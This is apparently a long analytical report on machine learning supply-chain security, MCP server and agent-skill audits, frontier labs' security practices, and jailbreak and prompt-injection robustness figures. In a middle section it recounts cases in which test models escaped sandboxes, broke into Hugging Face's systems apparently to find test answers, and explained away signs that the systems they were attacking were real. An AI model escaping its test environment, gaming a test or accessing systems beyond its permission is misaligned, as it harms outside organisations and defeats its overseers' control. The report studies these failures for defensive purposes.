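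Better scanners could make the alarms worth reading. DITTO, a scanner built by Qin and colleagues, uses a language model to judge what each suspicious function is for. In their own tests, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged about seven of 959 harmless ones. At that rate, the company would get around 70 false alarms instead of 2,504, and about one alarm in eight would be real. For any model with a safetensors copy, the company could avoid the remaining false alarms by opening that copy instead of the pickle file.

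## What do audits of machine learning libraries, repositories and agent tools find?

A model saved in a safe file still depends on other code, including the library that runs it and any programs it can call. Automated scanners flag from 6% to 47% of the tools that developers share for language models, depending on the scanner and what it counts as a weakness. People have checked only a small part of these results by hand. None of the audits shows that machine learning code is worse than comparable software.

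### Security policies in ordinary open-source software

A security policy tells people how to report a flaw privately, so developers can fix it before attackers learn of it. On GitHub, the main website for sharing code, projects usually put the policy in a file called SECURITY.md. *An Empirical Study of Security-Policy Related Issues in Open Source Projects* (Kanaji, Reid and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 study of popular GitHub projects that found the file in only 7% of them.

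*On Categorizing Open Source Software Security Vulnerability Reporting Mechanisms on GitHub* (Kancharoendee, Phichitphanphong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 303 of 679 projects (45%) from PyPI, the main collection of Python packages, had a policy for reporting security flaws. Every project in the sample had a published security advisory, a public notice of a flaw. Developers who have dealt with one reported flaw are probably more likely to explain how to report the next, so 45% seems too high for Python projects in general.

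The team also scored the projects with the OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that checks for practices such as keeping dependencies (the outside packages a project uses) up to date. Projects with a policy scored significantly higher on eight of the ten other practices.

This doesn't show that writing a policy improves the other practices on the list, because careful developers may do both. Age may also matter, since older projects have had more time to adopt every practice. Termphaiboon, Kula and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the SECURITY.md in the Dependency Chain*, examined 211 of the projects with a policy and found that 184 (87%) were older than GitHub's SECURITY.md feature, introduced in May 2019.

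People don't always follow the policies either. Kancharoendee and colleagues counted 787 security issues that people posted publicly in 58 projects after those projects had set up private reporting channels.

No one seems to have done an equivalent count of policies or Scorecard results for machine learning projects. This is surprising, because the Scorecard is automatic and anyone could run it on the most popular machine learning libraries.

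### Flaws in machine learning frameworks

Frameworks are the libraries that developers use to build and run models. *Machine Learning Testing* (2019), a research survey, describes an early study that found several vulnerabilities in the frameworks Caffe, TensorFlow and Torch. Most were bugs that made a program crash, run forever or use up its memory.

*On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems* (2024) analyses a much larger set of 3,049 vulnerabilities, drawn from the public CVE catalogue of known flaws and from tools including TensorFlow, PyTorch and Keras. People identified and reported most of these flaws, so they are firmer evidence than a scanner's output. But the total is not a rate, and like the vulnerability counts for Microsoft's products, it depends on how hard people look for flaws.

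The paper concludes that flaws in deep learning systems are harder to detect and fix. A good test would be how long developers take to fix them. For ordinary software, Termphaiboon and colleagues cite a study of 450 Java, Python and Ruby projects in which fixes for vulnerable dependencies often took three to five months. Without a matching figure for machine learning frameworks, it's unclear whether their developers are slower.

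### How a scanner's errors change the result

Audits of agent tools cover thousands of programs, so researchers rely on scanners, and even a fairly good scanner can give a misleading percentage. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 tools (5%) have a flaw. The scanner detects 90% of the flawed tools and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 45 | 5 | 50 |
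| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| All tools | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The scan flags 14% of tools as flawed, nearly three times the true share, and 95 of its 140 flags (68%) are wrong. As with the pickle file scanner, this happens because sound tools far outnumber flawed ones.

If π is the true share of flawed tools, s the share of flawed tools that the scanner detects and f the share of sound tools that it wrongly flags, the reported share r is:

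r = πs + (1 − π)f, so π = (r − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, π = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05, which is correct. But the answer is very sensitive to f. If f were 12%, the same scan would imply that only 2.6% of tools were flawed. A researcher who checked 200 sound tools by hand and found 20 false alarms would have a 95% interval for f of about 7% to 15%. That interval includes 14%, where π is zero, so the researcher couldn't rule out that every tool was sound.

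### Model Context Protocol servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard for connecting language models to other software. An MCP server is a program that uses this standard to offer a model tools, such as searching a database or sending an email, and the model chooses which to call. If the bank's public agent changed customers' account details through an MCP server that required no login, a stranger could connect to the server and change them too.

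For *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 1,899 MCP servers in March 2025 and ran a general code scanner on the 583 that had at least ten stars from GitHub users. The scanner flagged 42 of these (7.2%), most often for passwords or access keys left in the code. The abstract mentions only the larger number of servers, so readers could mistake 7.2% for a share of all 1,899.

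Two researchers labelled 25 of the flagged vulnerabilities by hand to check whether language models had categorised them correctly, but they did not measure how many were real.

The team also looked for tool poisoning, a kind of prompt injection that hides instructions in a tool's description. A specialised scanner ran successfully on 73 of 83 randomly sampled servers and found possible poisoning in four of them (5.5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 13%).

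The largest scan of server code with a published error rate is by Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*. In August 2026, the official public registry listed 21,643 servers, and he could obtain code for 14,353. His scanner searched the code for 31 patterns and flagged 15.2% of the servers, including 11.1% for a high-severity weakness. He then checked 42 flags of each kind by hand:

| Weakness | Servers flagged | Correct flags, out of 42 | Corrected share of servers |
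|---|---|---|---|
| Open to the network without proper access control | 9.57% | 30 | 6.83% |
| Dependencies without a fixed or verified version | 2.96% | 39 | 2.75% |
| Fetches web addresses without checking them | 1.33% | 30 | 0.95% |
| Outsiders' input may run as a command | 1.06% | 7 | 0.18% |
| Permissions that are too broad | 0.88% | 10 | 0.21% |
| Careless handling of passwords and keys | 0.69% | 16 | 0.26% |
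| Passes a user's login credentials on to other services | 0.68% | 33 | 0.54% |

After correction, about 7.6% of servers had a high-severity weakness. The scanner did well when the pattern was itself the flaw, such as a missing version number, but badly when the danger depended on how the program later used a value.

Overall, 165 of the 294 flags he checked (56%) were correct. This average gives rare weaknesses as much weight as common ones. Weighting each kind of weakness by the number of servers it affected would raise the figure to about 68%.

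Kraishan calls his corrected rates lower bounds because they don't account for flaws the scanner missed, and I think the true rates could be much higher. He inspected 120 unflagged files, found real flaws in two and described this miss rate as small. But the scan covered 248,817 files. If the 120 were typical, about 4,000 unflagged files would contain a flaw, compared with roughly 3,000 correct flags, so the scanner may have missed more flaws than it found. This estimate is very rough because it rests on only two cases, and many of the missed flaws could be in servers that the scanner had already flagged for something else.

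The scan found no tool poisoning, although Hasan and colleagues had found possible cases in four of only 73 servers. This may be partly because the scanner recovered tool descriptions from just 4,238 of 13,051 repositories and could recognise only openly worded instructions. Some of the four earlier cases may also be false alarms. Obvious poisoning is probably rare, but neither study provides much evidence about well-hidden instructions.

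Even an accurate audit can go out of date quickly. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed in ways the registry doesn't flag to users. Most of these had a rewritten description, which may be harmless. But 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different internet host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of the moves were routine, but a user's software couldn't distinguish them from a takeover.

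*A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) reports that 11.2% of 8,060 servers contain code that may call sensitive functions. This figure is based on what a server can do, so it would include the bank's account-changing server however well the bank protected it. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) collects 53 publicly reported vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Because the study started from known flaws, it doesn't estimate how common such flaws are.

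### Testing servers that are running

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, tested servers over the internet in July 2026. Live testing can show whether a server's operator has put it behind a login, which a code scan can't. Padilla confirmed that 640 were real MCP servers, sent test requests to 414 of them and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report. Some let an outsider tamper with database queries or read files that should have been inaccessible.

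At most 16% of the tested servers had one of these vulnerabilities, and the share is lower if some servers had several. Outsiders can't yet check most of the findings, because 49 of the 68 reports are confidential while developers work on fixes.

In the paper's tests, 91.8% of servers didn't use OAuth, a common login standard that MCP treats as optional. A server without OAuth isn't necessarily vulnerable, because one that provides public weather data doesn't need a login, and a private one may use a different kind of access key. It's more worrying that the confirmed servers offered 687 tools that could run commands on the host computer without access controls.

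The results may not apply to all running servers. An internet scanning company had detected more than 21,000 public MCP endpoints by May 2026, so the 640 are about 3% of that total. The set of public servers also changes quickly. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed in his third round of measurements, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. All these figures are for servers that provide tools, and they don't measure how many servers that run models are open to the internet.

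### Shared agent skills

An agent skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with scripts, for a task such as reviewing code. A language-model agent loads the skill when it appears relevant, and any scripts run with the agent's permissions.

In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used fixed rules and language models to scan 31,132 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. The scanner flagged 26.1% of the skills for at least one vulnerability and 5.2% for a high-severity pattern, such as deliberately obscured code.

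The audit defined "vulnerability" very broadly, to include code written to cause harm, careless code, and anything that could enable harm, such as access to more files than a task needs. Its scanner flagged 67.4% of security-testing skills, but a skill that tests whether someone can break into a system naturally contains code for breaking in.

In a test on hand-labelled skills, 86.7% of the scanner's flags were correct, and it found 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. Taken at face value, these figures imply that 26.1% × 0.867 / 0.825 = 27.4% of skills are vulnerable. This is close to the 26.1% that the scanner flagged because its false alarms and misses almost cancel out.

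However, the share of correct flags depends on how common vulnerable skills are in the labelled set. If half of the labelled skills were vulnerable, the scanner would have wrongly flagged about 12.7% of the sound ones. At that rate, about 19% of skills in the whole collection would be vulnerable and only 61% of the flags would be correct.

Results differ even more between the marketplaces' own scanners. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub flagged 46.8% of its skills as suspicious, Skills.sh 23.0% and SkillsDirectory 6.0%. The marketplaces offer somewhat different skills, but many skills appear on more than one, so differences between the scanners probably explain much of the gap.

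The team collected 238,180 skills and examined 2,887 flagged cases together with the GitHub project that each skill came from. A skill that reads cloud passwords may look like theft on its own but make sense in a project for managing cloud servers. Only 15 of the 2,887 cases (0.52%) still looked suspicious after this check. That percentage is a share of flagged cases, not the rate of malicious skills overall.

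The result from Holzbauer and colleagues also doesn't contradict the 26.1%, because they were looking for malicious skills, and a well-meant skill can still be badly written. Their method could miss an attacker who builds a convincing project around a harmful skill. *SkillProbe* (2026) cites a study that checked the behaviour of 98,380 skills and confirmed that attackers used some of them to steal data or take control of agents.

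A harmless skill can also become dangerous later. Holzbauer and colleagues found seven abandoned GitHub repositories that an attacker could take over, affecting 121 skills that marketplaces still listed. One of them had more than 1,000 installations. A scan of its current files would find no harmful code, because the attacker would add it after the takeover.

### Is machine learning code worse than comparable software?

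MCP servers look much safer than ordinary packages on the raw figures. Hasan and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 7.2% of MCP servers. They cite studies in which 46% of Python packages had at least one security issue and 40% of JavaScript packages on npm depended on code with a known vulnerability.

But the npm figure includes flaws in other people's code, and the studies used different methods, as Hasan and colleagues acknowledge. They also suspect that existing scanners miss many of the problems in MCP servers.

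The median MCP server in one study had about 925 lines of code in nine files, compared with 21,168 lines and 142 files in earlier studies of open-source software. Larger programs have more places for flaws. In Kraishan's statistical model, the odds of a high-severity finding are about 2.5 times as high for a server with 40 files, the most he collected from any repository, as for one with nine. Older servers also had higher odds. The model covers only MCP servers, so it can't show how they compare with other software of the same size.

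None of these studies compares machine learning code with other software while controlling for project age and size, so they don't show whether machine learning code is better or worse. A fair comparison could run the same scanner on 500 MCP servers and 500 ordinary network programs of similar age and length, written in the same languages.

The researchers would still need to check a sample from each group by hand. The scanner from the earlier example would flag 18% of programs in a group where 10% were flawed, and 14% in a group where 5% were flawed. The same four-point gap could appear between two groups with the same share of flawed programs if the scanner raised slightly more false alarms on one group's code.

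## How well do frontier developers secure their models and test environments?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. Outsiders cannot scan their data centres the way researchers scan public code, so the best evidence about their security comes from failures they have disclosed. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies have since tightened their test environments. There is much less public evidence about how well they protect their models from theft.

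### Model weights, know-how and test environments

A developer's most valuable files are usually its model weights. A thief who copies them isn't bound by the developer's safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copy. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, but that this would probably become less common.

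Because model weights are large, a developer can slow their theft by limiting outgoing traffic. A trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, take up two terabytes. A thief who could send out 100 megabytes a second could copy them all in under six hours. At a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, copying would take about 231 days, which would give staff far longer to notice.

Training code and know-how are harder to secure. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), the techniques that improve models are spread across source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and someone can explain some of them in a brief conversation. Limits on outgoing network traffic don't prevent employees from sharing techniques this way.

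Developers also need to secure their test environments so that the model being tested can't get out. To find out whether a model can break into computers, they tell it to attack practice targets inside a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the company's other systems and usually from the internet. They switch off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, because a model that refuses to attack anything wouldn't show what it can do.

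Blocking outgoing traffic helps with both problems. Encrypting stored weights helps only against thieves.

### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels. Each is defined by the attackers that a developer should be able to stop:

| Level | Attackers the developer should stop |
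|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable state hacking organisations |
| SL5 | Those organisations' top-priority operations |

Levels 4 and 5 concern the same attackers, but level 5 assumes that a state has made the developer a priority rather than one target among many. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) describes level 5 attackers as having state infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. The standard's first version appeared only in 2026, so auditors have had little time to check developers against it.

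Even with a detailed standard, a developer's security level is hard to verify from outside. A company that has never detected a theft may have excellent protection, or it may have missed one.

RAND also described attackers as they were in 2024, and AI models may have made some of them more dangerous since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A criminal gang with such a model might manage attacks that only a state could have carried out in 2024. A developer whose security was once enough to stop gangs would then need something closer to level 4 to stop them.

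### What five companies commit to

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* identifies protecting its models from theft, sabotage and manipulation as one of the areas where the company has to improve quickly. The roadmap sets public goals, which are a weaker commitment than a promise to withhold a model until it is protected well enough.

In August 2026, Anthropic gave more detail in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its security team had concluded in April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and product teams stopped developing most new features. The company reduced the number of accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity.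 Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old work, and most had done so by early summer.

OpenAI's safeguard requirements depend on what a model can do. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model at the Critical level of cybersecurity capability needs stronger safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out this level for its new model Astra, and on 1 September that Astra had reached it.

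OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets out the resulting rules. Model-written code must run in stronger sandboxes, and breaking into one program or supporting service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet or another internal network. The strictest rules cover Astra and all cyber-related work. When OpenAI published this on 18 August, it had only started to implement some of the requirements, and a significant number of training and test jobs were still on hold until they complied. At Astra's release, OpenAI's *Safety overview* also listed encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

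These are practical measures, but neither Anthropic's August post nor *Path to Astra* gives a RAND level. Anthropic wrote that its model Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers, but didn't say whether the company could stop them.

For Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the most recent comparison is Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks. It covers safety policies in general, so it gives little detail on security. The table combines it with the companies' own statements:

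| Company | Recent commitment or measure | Gap named in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Goals against theft and sabotage; less access to weights | Danger thresholds described in words, without numbers |
| OpenAI | Stricter isolation for models at the Critical level | Leadership can override the internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | Framework now covers models used inside the company | Unclear who can halt a release without executives' agreement |
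| Meta | More detailed threat modelling; rewards for reports of catastrophic risks | No mechanism for auditing its framework |
| xAI | Updated safety framework | Crossing a threshold doesn't trigger a decision about release |

A developer can have many technical controls but nobody with the authority to act on what they reveal. The gaps named for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI are all of this kind.

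The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached danger thresholds. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. A few weeks later, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, so a company with a weaker pledge can still stop, but the decision depends on its judgement at the time, when it has the most to lose by stopping.

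### How much the AI Safety Index shows about security

Seven researchers and governance experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and the companies' survey answers. The Institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential.

There is no grade for security. The three closest areas are safety frameworks, risk assessment (which includes outside testing and rewards for reporting flaws), and existential safety (which includes monitoring and control of models inside the company).

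| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |

Small differences between these grades mean little. OpenAI fell from C+ in the previous edition to C with a score of 2.28, and the cutoff for a C+ was apparently 2.3. If the six areas counted equally, one reviewer grading OpenAI a whole letter higher in one area would have added 1/42, or 0.024, to its score, enough to keep its C+. The gap between Anthropic (2.66) and xAI (0.65) is far too large to explain this way.

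The grades depend on companies' openness as well as their practice. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the Institute's survey and took the top five places. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer and came last. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also counts toward the grade, as one of the 37 indicators. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, a political position that has little to do with how well the company protects its models.

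Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of publishing models for anyone to download. This is partly right about security. Nobody needs to steal weights that are already public, so RAND's levels hardly apply to them. But a developer of open models still has to protect its training data, unreleased models and test environments.

A company can also get a good grade in the index despite a serious weakness. Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because it ran a broad set of tests and worked with many outside testers. Five weeks after the index stopped collecting evidence, models in one of OpenAI's tests got out onto the internet. The risk assessment indicators cover how thoroughly a company tests for danger, and a company that tests more has more test environments to secure.

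### Three ways that tests reached real organisations

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) describes how models in a cybersecurity test got past the controls meant to isolate them. They reached the internet through a shared internal service, then broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, apparently to find answers to the test. They downloaded four private code repositories. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

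OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw a model using the internet without permission | Leaders of incident response apparently didn't learn how significant this was |
| 27 June | An alert led staff to unauthorised activity in a cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
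| 5 July | Staff found that models had taken control of the shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 8 July | Models reached the internet again | None |
| 11 to 13 July | Models broke into Hugging Face | None |
| 19 and 20 July | A new alert led staff to the connection with Hugging Face | OpenAI stopped the test |

The test ended twelve days after the models got back onto the internet. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alert.

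The monitoring wasn't good enough, but it did work on 27 June, when staff investigated the activity, correctly traced it to the test, and let it run. I think this is the most worrying entry in the table, because better monitoring alone wouldn't have changed the decision to let it run.

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible test tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages between models in separate runs. The impossible tasks weren't rare. No model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with each other, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Some of the 198 may have been very hard rather than impossible, but OpenAI could have removed or checked them in advance.

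OpenAI also points out that the versions its customers use have safeguards that the tested models lacked. In its early experiments, the usual instructions and software reduced models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about the products, but it is little evidence that the next test of this kind will be safe, because that test will again need models with fewer safeguards.

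Anthropic's three incidents had a simpler cause. An outside organisation was running the tests, and somebody had mistakenly left its environment connected to the internet, so the models didn't have to break out. The models had been told they had no internet access, so they may have thought real computers were part of the exercise. Anthropic considers this only a partial excuse, because its early analysis suggests that the models explained away evidence that the systems were real and were willing to do harm to solve the task.

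The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported on 4 August that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the internet, which the institute had deliberately let it access. Better isolation can't prevent this if the test needs the internet, so the tester has to watch the model and stop it when it leaves its assigned targets.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the companies haven't published how many comparable tests ran without trouble. Large numbers of runs do make rare failures likely. If each run has a probability p of reaching an outside system, the chance that at least one of n runs does so is:

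1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run has a one in 10,000 chance of escaping its test environment, the chance of at least one escape in 10,000 runs is 63%. A second barrier that stops 99 of every 100 escapes lowers this to about 1%, but only if the two barriers fail independently. If the same wrong setting disables both, the second adds no protection. OpenAI ran its tests in separate sandboxes, but many of them could reach the same internal service, so a flaw in that service weakened the isolation of all of those sandboxes.

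### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI shut down the internal prototype and the models derived from it, and moved the prototype's weights to restricted storage. It paused some training of its newest models, including Astra, for two weeks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and on 1 September the company was still holding back some smaller experiments.

The most useful change may be a new rule for alerts. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Previously, staff needed a reason to stop a test. If the new rule had applied on 27 June, the test should have stopped, because staff had already confirmed that the activity was real.

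OpenAI also now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which its most capable models use tools. It has given two different accounts of what it monitored before. On 18 August, it wrote that it had concentrated on models in internal use and on large training runs. In the technical report eight days later, it described a focus on internal coding rather than research work. If the second account is right, the training runs in which models first learned to probe their surroundings may have had little such monitoring.

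The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. A company that spent $5 million on running models in tests would therefore pay about $1 million more to monitor them. That is expensive for a routine precaution, but probably cheap compared with a two-week delay in training.

OpenAI says its new monitoring system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened and then tested it on the same events. That makes the result fairly weak evidence that the system would catch a future incident, which may look different.

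OpenAI, one of the best-funded developers, is also adding rules to its incident response plan for models that act outside their limits, including rules on who may stop a test. Six years earlier, in 2020, Microsoft's interviewers listed incident playbooks among the things that machine learning lacked.

Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests and, briefly, its internal ones. It admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. A new monitor blocks a model's attempts to leave the environment before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched the records of recent internal tests and found no case of a model breaking out of the sandbox to reach outside systems, but it did find several misconfigurations that models had used.

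In April, before all this, Anthropic had carried out a large security drive to strengthen the systems that hold weights and customer data. It later concluded that this work had not covered its tests, especially those that other organisations ran. For most of those external tests, it had only reviewed a sample of the records afterwards.

Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules:

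- Run tests without internet access by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test begins.
- Confirm that each task is solvable, because models often look for other routes when it isn't.
- Tell the model what it must not do. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
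- Monitor the model continuously and end the run if it leaves its assigned targets.

These rules address the known causes well, but Anthropic has asked its partners to commit to them without explaining how it will check that they comply.

In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, such as broken tasks or ways for a model to cheat. Reviewers dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in use. Anthropic is now tightening the conditions for dismissing a warning. An engineer who checks thousands of flagged pickle files faces the same temptation to dismiss correct warnings.

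Anthropic has some evidence that faulty training environments matter. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did nothing as severe. The experiment supports fixing the environments, but Anthropic doesn't claim that cheating in training is the only cause.

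### Who checks the companies

OpenAI arranged an unusually detailed outside review by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, which published a 91-page analysis of the models' behaviour on the same day as OpenAI's own report. It also hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings. But OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings of 26 May, 27 June and 5 July, as well as the detection on 19 July. The public therefore knows about OpenAI's missed chances mainly from OpenAI itself. The company deserves credit for publishing facts that embarrass it, but an outside reviewer with access to the earlier alerts might have found more.

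Anthropic said in August that it planned an independent review of its incidents with METR. In Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments*, the company also lists METR and the British and American government institutes among the organisations that have tested its models. Such tests depend on the developer's cooperation. Most legal checks are recent or still to come:

| Check | Status |
|---|---|
| EU duties for the most capable general-purpose models | In force |
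| EU robustness and cybersecurity duties for high-risk systems | Law, but not yet in force |
| Yearly audits in Illinois | From 2028 |
| Testing by government institutes in the UK and US | Voluntary |
| Outside evaluators embedded in the companies | Voluntary pledges |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them against attacks and to protect both the models and the computers that hold them. The European Commission sent requests for information in August 2026. Answers can reveal missing policies, but OpenAI had monitoring and a response plan on 27 June, and both might have looked adequate in a written answer. The Act's duties for high-risk systems will matter more to companies like the bank with the loan model.

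Embedded evaluators could watch how staff handle an alert in real time, which an annual audit cannot do. But companies can withdraw from voluntary pledges, as four did, fully or partly, with their pledges to pause.

More outside testing also carries a risk. Anthropic's three incidents happened in another organisation's environment, and the fourth during a government institute's test. Every additional tester who receives a model with reduced safeguards needs a sandbox as good as the developer's. Auditors who only review records avoid this problem. They could draw 50 serious alerts at random from the past year and check how quickly staff responded, who decided whether to continue, and whether that decision was right. Auditors could also stage an unannounced drill, in which a harmless program tries to leave a test environment, and time how long the company takes to stop it.

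## How much robustness testing do frontier developers report, and what do outside tests find?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI all report tests in which somebody attacks their language models, and Google reports automated safety tests. The results are hard to compare, partly because developers publish many headline figures without saying how many attempts the attacker had. The best safeguards now take outside testers much longer to defeat than they used to, but the testers have still defeated them.

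### What a robustness test consists of

The tester starts with a list of outcomes that should never happen. For the bank's public agent, one would be sending a loan to an account supplied in a stranger's message. The tester then limits the attackers to, say, 15 attempts or a day's work, and decides which safeguards are switched on and whether attackers can see the model's replies and adapt. After each attempt, a person or a second model judges whether the forbidden outcome occurred. The result is the attackers' success rate, so lower is better.

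In a misuse test, the attacker is the user, who wants help with something the developer forbids. A jailbreak is an input that gets past the safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works across a range of forbidden requests. In a prompt-injection test, the user is the victim, and the attacker controls only some of the text that the model reads.

A model can do well on one test and badly on the other. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the model gave a forbidden answer to 1% or 2% of harmful chat requests when users tried to jailbreak it. The rate was 30% on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. Attackers succeeded 33% of the time on AgentDojo, a prompt-injection test. The bank could infer little from the low chat figure about whether the same model could safely read applicants' letters.

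### Why the number of attempts matters

If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, the same formula as for escapes from a test environment.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries, whether one person makes them all or 100 people make one each.

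Real attempts aren't independent, as some published results show. The security firm Gray Swan tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with strong prompt injections. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for the later Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards:

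| Model | Attempts | Observed success rate | Rate if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6 | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |

The last column is based on the single-attempt rate, which was 17.8% for Opus 4.6. At that rate, eight independent attempts would have been enough to reach roughly 78.6%.

This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose attackers succeed on 20% of attempts in half of the scenarios and never succeed in the other half, so the average is 10%. After 20 attempts on each scenario, they would have succeeded in about 49% of them, whereas a uniform 10% rate would give 88%. Readers therefore can't work out the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one, and the developer has to measure and publish both.

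The setting can matter even more than the number of attempts. In a restricted coding environment, Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, attackers succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts, even with safeguards on. A company that read only the coding result might conclude that the model was safe to use on its staff's computers.

Results for later models vary just as much. VentureBeat reports that single attack attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded 7.03% of the time in a coding environment, or 2.09% with safeguards. In a browser, professional red-teamers hijacked it in 31% of cases before safeguards. Opus 4.8 wasn't necessarily less robust than Opus 4.6 in coding environments, since the attacks may have been stronger.

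Prompt injection succeeded against Opus 5 in none of 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what the model encounters on the web, the true success rate could be about 2%. But they weren't a random sample, and attackers will look for situations the testers didn't think of.

### What five developers report

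Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 covers harmful requests in single messages and longer conversations, misuse of the model as an agent, and prompt injection. In longer conversations, the model handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but requests about surveillance and influence operations worse. When tested as an agent without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products, it refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model tested.

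Anthropic's customers may not all get the same protection. Anthropic found that the earlier Opus 5 handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on Anthropic's own website than through programmer access without such instructions. Before building its agent on the model, the bank would need to know which version a published rate describes.

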